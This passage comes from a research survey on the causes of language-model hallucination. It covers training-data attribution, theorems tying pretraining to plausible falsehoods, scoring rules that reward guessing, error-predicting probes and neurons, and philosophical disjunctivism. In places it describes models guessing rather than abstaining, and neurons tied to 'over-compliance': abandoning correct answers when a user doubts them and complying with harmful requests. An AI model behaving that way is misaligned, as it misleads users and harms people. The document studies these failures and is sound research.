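The passages that support a fact (corroboration) are thus often not the ones that most affect the answer (contribution). But the last column favours TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar selects passages by their gradients. The column also measures the effect of repeating a passage at the end of training, which may differ from its effect the first time.

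This matters most for well-known facts. If thousands of pages state a fact, the model learns it early, and by the end of training one more such page changes the model very little. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason supporting passages were less common among the top results for the most frequent facts. As with the two copies of the leaflet, a source can get a low score because others contain the same information.

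For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages supported the answer. Some other passages gave partial support. When the question was about Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable answer. The model also correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. If so, the answer was correct by luck, and checking its accuracy would not have revealed the guess. Some passages were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

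Ruis and colleagues found a similar mixture. They searched the 500 most influential documents for each of 40 factual questions, and found the answer for 55% of the questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with a 35-billion-parameter model. These percentages include the questions each model answered correctly and the half it answered wrongly.

For arithmetic and algebra, the corresponding figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of the answers were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents instead tended to show how to do a similar calculation, for instance by using a formula for the slope of a line. A model can therefore produce a correct answer from a learnt procedure, even when no influential text states that answer.

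### Tracing false answers

Few studies trace false answers that a model produced without anyone planting the error. Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on 1,592 of their model's answers that had been marked wrong, and found a supporting passage for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model had answered that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, but the answer key listed only "comedian".

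Much more often, the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as a name. Chang and colleagues conclude that when the model is wrong, it is often guessing from partial information. The 28.5% figure is rough because the program that checked for support misclassified one passage in eight. It would also be misleading to compare it with the 51.5% for correct answers, which includes questions the model got wrong.

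Most other researchers plant errors in the training data and test whether a method can find them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that real collections of text have no known right answer to judge a method against. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted both wrong answers and explanations that did not fit their answers. Which of these a method found depended partly on how the researchers defined the behaviour to be explained. These experiments test a method well, but they cannot show where fabricated answers come from, because the researchers ensured that a responsible text exists. *HART* (2026) traces hallucinations to a type of error and to outside evidence about the facts, not to training data.

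An influence function can score training documents for any answer, because its formula has no term for truth. If a model learnt the Fenwick Museum's opening hours, the museum's web page should be influential, whereas pages about other museums should be influential if it made the hours up. Both sets of scores explain the answer in the same sense, but only in the first case does a training text state the answer. This difference separates grounded answers from fabricated ones, but not true answers from false ones, since a model can repeat a false answer from a mistaken web page.

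### How the training objective leads to errors

Another explanation attributes false answers to what training rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives errors from the objective of predicting text, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revise this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Here "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood.

The argument uses the model as a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and suppose the training text contains no false statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Its test is an equal mix of statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen false ones. The theorem is:

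share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements. It is small if the model is calibrated in this limited sense. Pretraining tends to make it small, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by scaling its probabilities for those statements up or down.

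Both kinds of classification error lead to false output. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice the statement's share of the test. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model gives all rejected statements, valid or false, about as much total probability as the training distribution does, so the rest of that probability goes to false statements.

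A model can learn to recognise bad spelling because spelling has patterns, which birthdays lack. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Leaving out one statement at random would then have a 20% chance of removing the model's only information about someone's birthday. By this reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthday the training text doesn't include.

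If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be of this kind. A model that imitates the text will give a date, and 364 out of 365 such guesses will be wrong. The full theorem is slightly weaker. If s is the share of statements that are the only one on their subject and N is the number of statements, then with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

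With 364 wrong dates per person, this gives a minimum of about 18%, less δ. With only a million statements, the minimum would be below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method can keep the rate to about 20.1% in the larger case, so the minimum could not be much higher. The theorem does not imply that a model gets birthdays wrong if they appeared only once in its training data. The model may memorise those birthdays, and their number only indicates how many others are missing from the data.

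### A rate of error and a single error

The theorem explains why a model just after pretraining makes many errors about birthdays and few about capital cities, which its training text repeats often. It doesn't explain why the model gave a particular person's birthday as 3 March, or why that date was wrong. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 people will get about one right, and the theorem explains the correct guess in the same way as the wrong ones.

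Explaining why a model said that the Fenwick Museum closes at five still requires the pattern in other museums' hours. That pattern also violates the birthday calculation's assumption that every possible answer is equally likely. If 40% of museums close at five, guessing five will often be right, and the minimum error rate will be lower.

Published references are harder to fit into this account. Most books and articles appear in many places, so the model should have seen few of them only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would. This explanation is consistent with their general theorem, which allows for classifiers that are bad for any reason, but it means setting aside the simple prediction based on facts seen once. They report that later empirical work by Miao and Kearns (2025)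 largely confirms that prediction.

The minimum also applies only to calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes anything up, but its δ is large. Fine-tuning could in principle also make a language model fabricate less while increasing its δ.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that one reason made-up answers survive fine-tuning is how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a probability c of being right, it expects c points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests in the 2025 paper's survey gave no credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when:

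c − (1 − c)L > 0, or c > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

The researchers tested the effect of scoring rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They reduced errors by having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. The researchers then stated in each question how much credit a model would get for abstaining. Half a point for abstaining creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. Under this rule, the method raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30 when converted to the penalty scale. With credits equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, every model scored below zero on that scale without the method,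 so each would have scored higher by always abstaining.

The experiment shows that a scoring rule can discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. To find out whether such rules caused the errors of current models, researchers would still need to compare models trained and selected under different rules. Even then, the incentive would explain why a model answers instead of abstaining, but not which answer it gives.

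### Errors about facts the model knows

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that some errors could occur even if a model had learnt everything perfectly. In this account, parts of the model compete to determine the answer, and combining their contributions can produce more confidence than the parts justify. Karpowicz defines hallucination as this excess confidence. Because it can also accompany a correct answer, the theory does not explain why a particular answer is false. The amount of excess depends on how one divides the model into parts.

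Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their questions about pairs of similar scientists. They asked separately about the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist and whether it was compatible with the right one. The table compares the models' errors with their answers to these two checks:

| Model and setting | Error rate | Error rate when both checks were correct | Error rate otherwise | Share of errors with both checks correct |
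|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
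| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |

Between 36% and 80% of the errors occurred when the model had passed both checks, and at most 5.5% occurred when it had failed both. Missing facts therefore cannot by themselves explain most of these errors. They still matter, because every model erred more often on questions where it failed at least one check. The last column is high partly because the models usually passed both checks. Gemini at its high setting passed both for 97.7% of the questions, so there were few others it could get wrong.

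When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the context, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst made errors on 3.4% of the questions. The models could compare the scientists when given the facts, but often failed when they had to recall and compare the facts at the same time.

Hu and colleagues propose that a frequent association from pretraining overrides the decisive fact, as in Tong and colleagues' account of competing associations. A general preference for famous people does not explain the results. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but all eight configurations made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at its high setting was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. Perhaps models have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily.

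The associations that matter could be more specific, such as one between a scientist and a prize. Hu and colleagues could not count how often these occurred in training because the companies do not publish their training data. Repeating the experiment on a model with public training data, such as one OLMoTrace covers, would allow this count.

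## Whether right and wrong answers leave different traces inside the model

Explanations based on training data and training objectives attribute false answers to what happened before the model received the question. Researchers can also record the model's internal activity while it answers many questions and look for a pattern that occurs with wrong answers but not with right ones. They can find such a difference only if they take the same measurements in both groups, so even evidence for two mechanisms would have to come from one method.

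If a correct guess and a wrong one came from the same calculation, no measurement of the model can show which is correct. At best, a trace can show that an answer came from a process that usually leads to errors.

### What a probe detects

The usual tool is a linear probe, the kind of simple program that Brink and colleagues trained to identify an answer's source. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the same formula, σ(w · h + b), to predict whether an answer is correct. Here h is the model's state at one token and layer, and the probe learns w and b from answers that researchers have marked right or wrong. The vector w defines a direction in the space of possible states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

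Such probes can score very well. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on one collection of questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Non-linear probes improved on the linear ones by at most 0.01.

A high probe score shows that the state contains information related to correctness in an easily extracted form. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because later layers may ignore it. It may not even show that the model had organised the information this way, because part of a probe's success can come from its own training. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hewitt and Liang in which probes also achieved high accuracy on control tasks with random labels.

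Nor does a high score show that the state represents truth. Right answers tend to be about familiar subjects, to have high probabilities and to follow easy questions, and a probe could succeed by detecting any of these. Different comparisons would help to separate the possibilities:

| What the trace might track | Comparison that would test this |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar subject | Right and wrong answers about subjects the model knows equally well |
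| Low confidence | Right and wrong answers to which the model gave the same probability |
| A difficult question | Right and wrong attempts at the same question |
| Falsehood | True answers and false ones that the model learnt equally well from its training data |

If a trace disappears when researchers match answers for confidence, it was probably a sign of low confidence. Comparing attempts at the same question works only once the model has begun to answer, because its state before the first token is the same for every attempt. A probe applied before then can estimate how likely the model is to be right but cannot tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

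### Low confidence and control over the answer

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a simpler detector, the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. The study tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the average probability separated right from wrong answers better than the best probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, the AUROC was 0.752 for the average probability and 0.671 for the best probe.

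The probes in these models may therefore have detected little more than low confidence. One could test this by checking whether a probe still works among answers with equal probabilities. The models are small and mostly old, and confidence may be less useful for detecting errors in newer ones. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* points out that as models learn to express uncertainty, their remaining errors are mostly confident ones. Cheang and colleagues' detectors, including one based on probability, already did poorly on associated hallucinations.

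Roy and colleagues also tested whether the direction they found controls the answer. They calculated the difference between the average states for wrong and right answers, and shifted the model's state along it just before the answer began. They tried three strengths in each direction, and no wrong answer became right in any model.

The direction may have been a by-product of the errors rather than a cause. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that their intervention, at a single layer and position, may have been badly chosen. Its success rate of exactly zero is surprising, since Yu and colleagues found that even random noise could make a model prefer the right answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this way of correcting errors than against the existence of a direction that would work.

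### Neurons that predict errors

A more specific claim is that a few individual neurons are responsible for errors. A neuron here is one of the units between the two matrices of an MLP. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever declining. They then measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote the key words of the answer:

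contribution = length of the vector this neuron adds / length of the vector its whole layer adds

Gao and colleagues trained a probe to predict errors from these contributions, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up at most 0.035% of the neurons in any model they tested.

For the tests, the researchers used new questions, including some about things that do not exist, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives the accuracy for four of the models, where guessing would score 50%:

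| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented things | Invented things, using random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

The high scores on questions about invented things are hard to interpret. The right response is presumably to decline or object, so the probe may have separated answers from refusals. In Mistral-7B, randomly chosen neurons did almost as well, which suggests the two kinds of response differ throughout the model.

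The choice of training questions also makes it unclear what the H-neurons track. Questions that a model always gets right probably differ in familiarity and difficulty from those it always gets wrong. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time because they wanted to avoid random variation, but those questions would have allowed comparisons between correct and incorrect attempts at the same question.

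Their interventions suggest that the neurons have a broader role. When they multiplied the neurons' activity by factors of up to three, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, to follow misleading text, to give up a correct answer when a user doubted it, and to comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

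If so, H-neurons do not indicate falsehood, since harmful instructions can be accurate. They would help explain why a model answers instead of declining, as the "known answer" features in Claude do, but not why it gives a particular answer. This interpretation fits less well with the finding that the same probes also predicted errors in the base versions of the models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Gao and colleagues infer that the tendency originates in pretraining, but the neurons may respond to something more general, such as guessing.

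Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and a medical version of it. They could again predict errors, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.811 for trivia, 0.974 for biomedical questions and 0.628 for questions people had typed into a search engine. But 19 of the 22 neurons the method selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons it left out. When several neurons carry much the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the choice is largely arbitrary. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The selected neurons can therefore help predict errors, but they are not the single place where the model produces them.

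If these neurons produced errors, switching them off should make the model more accurate. Instead, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when the researchers switched off random neurons in the same layers. Cavus and colleagues rightly take the fall as confirmation that the neurons affect the output, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if they caused errors. One possible reason is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong. If switching off the neurons made the model less compliant, it might have declined some questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

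Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the same neurons predict errors in different fields. They trained probes for five models on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the field they were trained on, but 0.563 in other fields. They conclude that hallucination is not a single mechanism.

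However, these fields also involve different tasks. The finance questions ask whether a statement sounds positive or negative, and the code questions ask whether a program has a security flaw. A model can misjudge either without making up a fact. Probes transferred better between sets of short factual questions. Cavus and colleagues' trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, although their biomedical probe reached only 0.626 on trivia. Many failures of recall may share a trace, even if no trace is common to all errors.

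### Errors despite knowledge

Unfamiliarity could explain many of these results, because models make most of their errors about things they have not learnt. To control for this, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues looked for wrong answers to questions that a model can answer (*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, 2024). They put each question six times to Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none were.

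They then asked the known questions again in different settings. One told the model to be truthful, another imitated a hesitant user, a third described a weak student taking a hard test, and a fourth began with three wrong answers to other questions. In these settings, the models answered 4% to 24% of the known questions wrongly. The instruction to be truthful caused some of these errors. For example, Llama first gave Greenland's national animal as the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

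A linear classifier sorted the model's states into correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Its accuracy was about 50% in most settings and 60% to 70% after the three wrong answers, compared with 33% for guessing, so the three groups left somewhat different traces. A reminder to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of the errors despite knowledge but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. This contrast follows partly from the definitions, since an error despite knowledge is one that the model avoids under another prompt.

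This objection applies less to an intervention on the model's internal state. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) calculated the average difference between states for correct and wrong answers, and added a multiple of it to the output of 48 attention heads. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance. The method supplies no outside facts, so the corrected answers must mostly have come from the weights, although some could be lucky guesses. It also worked where Roy and colleagues' intervention, at a single place, had failed.

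To find a trace of error, the most important comparison is between correct answers and errors when the model knew the fact in both cases. Probes could separate these groups, and a probe trained in one setting usually worked nearly as well in another. Simhi and colleagues infer that a similar mechanism underlies the errors in all the settings. Simply not knowing the facts cannot explain this result, although the model may have learnt some of the "known" facts less firmly than others.

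Low confidence is not a complete explanation either. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors despite knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Methods that relied on uncertainty did well on errors overall but much worse on this group, while linear probes did only slightly worse on it. So the probes must have used some information that the measures of certainty did not capture.

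When the models erred despite knowing the answer, they mostly did so on different questions. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, these errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16 between any two models, so most of them did not come from questions that are hard for every model. A question could still be hard for one model in particular. The natural next test would be to compare right and wrong answers to the same question under the same prompt.

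The 2024 experiments are also a reason to be cautious about very high probe scores. Many datasets supply a false answer to each question, so a probe trained on them learns what a model's state looks like when the model processes an error it didn't make. When Simhi and colleagues trained probes on these supplied answers, the probes were always worse at detecting the models' own errors.

### Comparing whole computations

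A probe measures the model's state at a few points. Attribution graphs map how features affect one another and the output, which lets researchers compare the calculations that led to right and wrong answers. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, making a graph for every step the model took to solve a problem.

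They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. A classifier learnt to predict from this list whether the step was correct. The tasks were true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic and school-level word problems. The scores are AUROCs:

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Linear probe | Graph classifier trained on a different task |
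|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.57 |

Unfamiliar subjects are unlikely to explain the result, because the errors are mistakes in reasoning about numbers and expressions already in the context, not made-up facts. Low confidence explains only part of it. The list of measures included the output's probability and the model's uncertainty, but removing the group that contained them lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.92 to 0.90. The classifier also kept its advantage over the other methods when Zhao and colleagues separated arithmetic problems with five, seven and ten operations. This only partly controls for difficulty, because steps within a problem can still vary in difficulty.

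The last column shows that the classifier mostly learnt features specific to one task. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic (0.91) and word problems (0.71), so a single classifier can learn several traces of error even if the tasks share none.

When Zhao and colleagues plotted the word-problem graphs in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. Some regions contained only correct steps, but none contained only errors. The researchers describe many of the errors as near misses that closely resemble valid calculations.

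One of their interventions supports this description. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph showed a highly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and got the right result, 147. The feature that caused the error was an ordinary multiplication feature, which the model presumably also needs for correct answers, but it was active one step too early. Zhao and colleagues corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak, and they present both cases as a proof of concept.

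Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, compared graphs for questions about images. They used 150 responses by Gemma 3 4B to questions from the HaloQuest benchmark, of which GPT-5 had labelled 50 as correct and 100 as hallucinated. Three of their five measures differed significantly:

| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated | Significant difference? |
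|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes on a path | 3.138 | 3.129 | No |
| Number of layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 | No |
| Distance between tokens that a path connects | 69.6 | 64.5 | Yes |
| How evenly activity is spread over features (entropy) | 3.748 | 3.705 | Yes |
| Share of activity in the strongest feature | 5.02% | 5.31% | Yes |

Information travelled slightly shorter distances between tokens in hallucinated responses than in correct ones, and a few features accounted for slightly more of the activity. A classifier using all five measures had an AUROC of 0.68, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The distance between tokens also depends on the length of the question and the response, which could differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to truth. Matching the responses for length, wording and confidence would show how much of the difference remains.

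*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* compares answers at a coarser level. The researchers grouped the features of Gemma 2 2B that tend to be active on the same texts, which gave 270 groups, and labelled each group by its apparent function. On NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions, groups for identifying countries, retrieving geographic facts and recalling entities were more active in truthful answers. A group for people's real names and roles was more active in false ones.

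The results were partly reversed on TruthfulQA. The group for identifying countries was more active in false answers, by about as much as it had been less active in them on NQ-Open. The groups for checking facts were more active in truthful answers. The researchers conclude that the errors on TruthfulQA come from too little checking of misleading associations, rather than from the poor coordination between fact-retrieving parts that they found on NQ-Open.

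The reversal is good evidence that activity in the country group is not a general sign of truth or falsehood. It is weaker evidence for two mechanisms, because the truthful and false answers were mostly answers to different questions. If NQ-Open's questions about countries were easy, the country group would be more active in truthful answers than in false ones, even if it worked the same way in both.

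## Whether an absent referent calls for a different kind of explanation

Researchers who look for a trace of error assume that right and wrong answers differ in kind only if something inside the model differs. Some philosophers reject the corresponding assumption about people, holding that seeing a thing and hallucinating it can be different kinds of mental event even if the brain activity is the same, because only seeing involves the thing itself. If something similar is true of language models, an answer about a real museum and an answer about a museum that never existed might need different kinds of explanation, even if the calculations behind them are very alike.

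### What disjunctivists deny

Suppose one person sees a bar stool, and another has a hallucination of one that they cannot tell from the real thing. A natural explanation is that both have the same kind of experience, which a real stool causes in only one case. Disjunctivists deny that the two experiences have the same nature (*The Disjunctive Theory of Perception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009), but they accept that a person may be unable to tell them apart. They can also accept that the experiences share some features, since both are cases of seeming to see a bar stool.

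The name comes from J. M. Hinton's 1967 analysis of the sentence "I seem to see a flash of light". Hinton took it to be short for a disjunction, or either-or statement: either I see a flash of light, or I have an illusion of one. On this reading, the speaker leaves open which of two events is happening, and does not report a third event, an experience common to both. This raises the question of how anyone could mistake one event for the other if they have no common nature. Hinton replied that they may only *seem* to have something in common. A person can fail to notice a difference between them without detecting a similarity.

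Paul Snowdon, who developed the view further, pointed out a gap in this argument. "She wrote down either 2 or an odd prime number" is an either-or statement but is equivalent to "she wrote down a prime number", which describes a single kind of thing. Hinton's paraphrase therefore shows at most that we can talk about how things seem without committing ourselves to a common experience, not that there is no such experience.

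According to Snowdon, the stool is part of the experience of seeing it, whereas a hallucination has no such part. John McDowell's reasons for disjunctivism concern knowledge. A sceptic might argue that a hallucination cannot give us knowledge of the world, that seeing is the same kind of experience, and that seeing therefore cannot give us knowledge either. McDowell denies that seeing and hallucinating are the same kind of experience. When it appears to someone that there is a stool, either this is a mere appearance or they are perceiving the fact that there is a stool, and only the second can ground knowledge.

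This epistemological disjunctivism is weaker than Snowdon's version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism*, it requires only that the two experiences provide different evidence, so they could still be the same kind of event in other respects. M. G. F. Martin's version is stronger. He defines an event's fundamental kind as the most specific answer to the question of what the event is. On his view, no hallucination can be of the same fundamental kind as seeing a stool.

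### The causal argument and its reverse

Howard Robinson's causal argument against disjunctivism has two premises:

1. For any case of seeing, there could be a hallucination with the same immediate cause, namely the same brain activity.
2. Events with the same immediate cause are of the same kind.

It follows that the kind of experience people have when they see a stool could also occur without a stool, which disjunctivists deny.

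Disjunctivists usually reject the second premise. In an example adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, forgers build an exact copy of the machine that prints genuine banknotes. Their notes are counterfeit, even though the last step in making them is the same as for real ones. Similarly, if a stool is part of the experience of seeing it, brain activity alone cannot produce that experience. Some opponents instead use a narrower premise, that the same brain activity always makes an experience *feel* the same. This would refute only disjunctivists who think seeing and hallucinating feel different.

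A second version of the argument runs in the opposite direction:

1. For any case of seeing, there could be a hallucination with the same immediate cause.
2. If a cause can produce a certain kind of event, it does so whenever any further conditions for that event hold.
3. A hallucination has no further conditions, because the right brain activity is enough to produce it.

The conclusion is that when someone sees a stool, the kind of event that occurs in a hallucination also occurs. This is harder for disjunctivists to reject, since the second premise is compatible with seeing requiring a stool. The conclusion is also compatible with their main claim, because seeing could include the common event and something more.

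The trouble is that the extra part may then have nothing to explain. Martin (2004), in *The limits of self-awareness*, raised this worry about his own position. Suppose James shrieks because he hallucinates a spider. Whatever explains the shriek must be something that a hallucination can have. If seeing a real spider has it too, it should be enough to explain the shriek in that case as well. The common factor would "screen off" the real spider. In terms of probability, a common factor C screens off a special factor S from an effect E if:

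P(E | C and S) = P(E | C)

Once we know that C is present, learning about S does not change how likely E is.

Martin replies with the example of an unattended bag at an airport. The bag causes a security alert because it is unattended, whether or not it contains a bomb. But unattended bags cause alerts only because some of them contain bombs. The common property, being unattended, therefore gets its power to explain from the special one, containing a bomb. Similarly, the fact that James's experience is indistinguishable from seeing a spider explains his shriek only because seeing a spider would make him shriek.

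To keep this reply, Martin has to give a purely negative description of such hallucinations, saying only that the person cannot tell them from seeing by reflection. If they had some positive feature that explained the shriek, seeing would have that feature too, and the worry would return. Many philosophers find this description too thin. Susanna Siegel objects that a dog can hallucinate but cannot reflect on its experiences, so its inability to tell them apart by reflection does not show which experience it is having.

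The bag example also raises two questions that are easy to confuse: why airports have the rule, and why this bag caused an alert. Bombs in other bags explain the rule. But given the rule, this bag would have caused the alert whatever was in it, so its contents do not explain the alert.

In *Naive Realism, Causation and Hallucination*, Moran instead rejects the third premise, that hallucinations need only the right brain activity. He argues that they must also have a certain kind of causal history, which cases of seeing never have. Someone could hallucinate a clock while facing a real one, so this extra condition cannot simply be that the object is absent. If Moran is right, the hallucinatory kind of event does not occur in seeing, and so cannot screen anything off. This protects disjunctivism by defining kinds of experience partly by their causes.

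### The objection from the science of perception

Tyler Burge's objection comes from the way psychologists explain vision. According to Goldhaber's (2019) summary in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, perceptual psychology is committed to the view that the same sensory stimulation produces the same kind of perceptual state, whether or not the person perceives correctly. For example, a psychologist would use the same account of how the visual system gets from a pattern of light to a perceived shape for both the distorted Ames room and an ordinary room.

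The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that Burge is best known for anti-individualism, the thesis that most states that represent the world depend for their nature on things beyond the individual. For example, a visual state might represent squareness partly because of how earlier states of that type were related to square things. On this view, a person can still be in that state when nothing square is present.

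Goldhaber defends epistemological disjunctivism against Burge's objection. According to Subotić (2023), in *Misfiring*, Goldhaber traces Burge's rejection of disjunctivism to assumptions about human rationality, rather than to the psychology alone. This weaker form of disjunctivism is easier to defend because two people could be in the same perceptual state while only one of them is in a position to know what is there. Burge's objection is more serious for anyone who denies that seeing and hallucinating share any perceptual state that a science could study.

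### Thoughts that depend on their objects

Another argument for a difference in kind concerns content, or how a thought or experience represents the world as being. Someone who looks at a clock and thinks "that clock is slow" has a thought about that particular clock. The demonstrative "that" picks out an object the thinker is attending to. If the person is hallucinating, "that clock" picks out nothing, so nothing could make the thought true in the same way. Some philosophers conclude that when a demonstrative thought does pick out an object, nobody could have had the same thought if that object had not existed.

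Michael Tye applies this idea to experience without making hallucination completely different. He proposes that the content of an experience has a slot for an object, together with a group of properties. In a hallucination the slot is empty, and Tye calls the content "gappy":

| Situation | Object in the slot | Properties represented |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing clock A | Clock A | Round, white, on the wall |
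| Seeing clock B, an exact copy | Clock B | Round, white, on the wall |
| Hallucinating a clock | None | Round, white, on the wall |

Tye identifies how an experience feels with the properties it represents, so all three experiences can feel the same. Their contents differ because their slots differ in what, if anything, fills them.

Inferring a difference in kind from a difference in content requires assuming that experiences with different accuracy conditions are different kinds of mental event. Burge rejects this assumption. It also has the awkward consequence that seeing clock A and seeing clock B would be different kinds of event, even though both are good cases of seeing. On this argument, the difference between a present object and an absent one would then have no special status.

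### Explaining actions by knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge is a mental state in its own right, not a belief with other ingredients added. The state is factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. His view agrees with disjunctivism that a person who sees that there is a stool is in a state that no hallucination could put them in. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view also allows a state common to seeing and hallucinating, in which it appears that there is a stool.

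Williamson defends treating knowledge as a real state partly on the grounds that it explains what people do. In his best-known example, a burglar spends all night searching a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. A true belief would explain the search less well. The burglar might have believed there was a diamond in the house only because someone had falsely told him it was under the bed. On finding nothing there, he would have given up his true belief and left.

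Williamson's argument is about people, but a similar contrast is possible for a language model that acts over many steps. Suppose two models are planning a visit to the Fenwick Museum, and both begin with the correct closing time of 5 p.m. One learnt it from the museum's web page. The other inferred it from the false generalisation that all museums in the county close at five. If both then find another museum in the county that closes at four, only the second model loses its basis for the answer. The source of each model's answer would help to explain why the second changed its plan and the first kept it.

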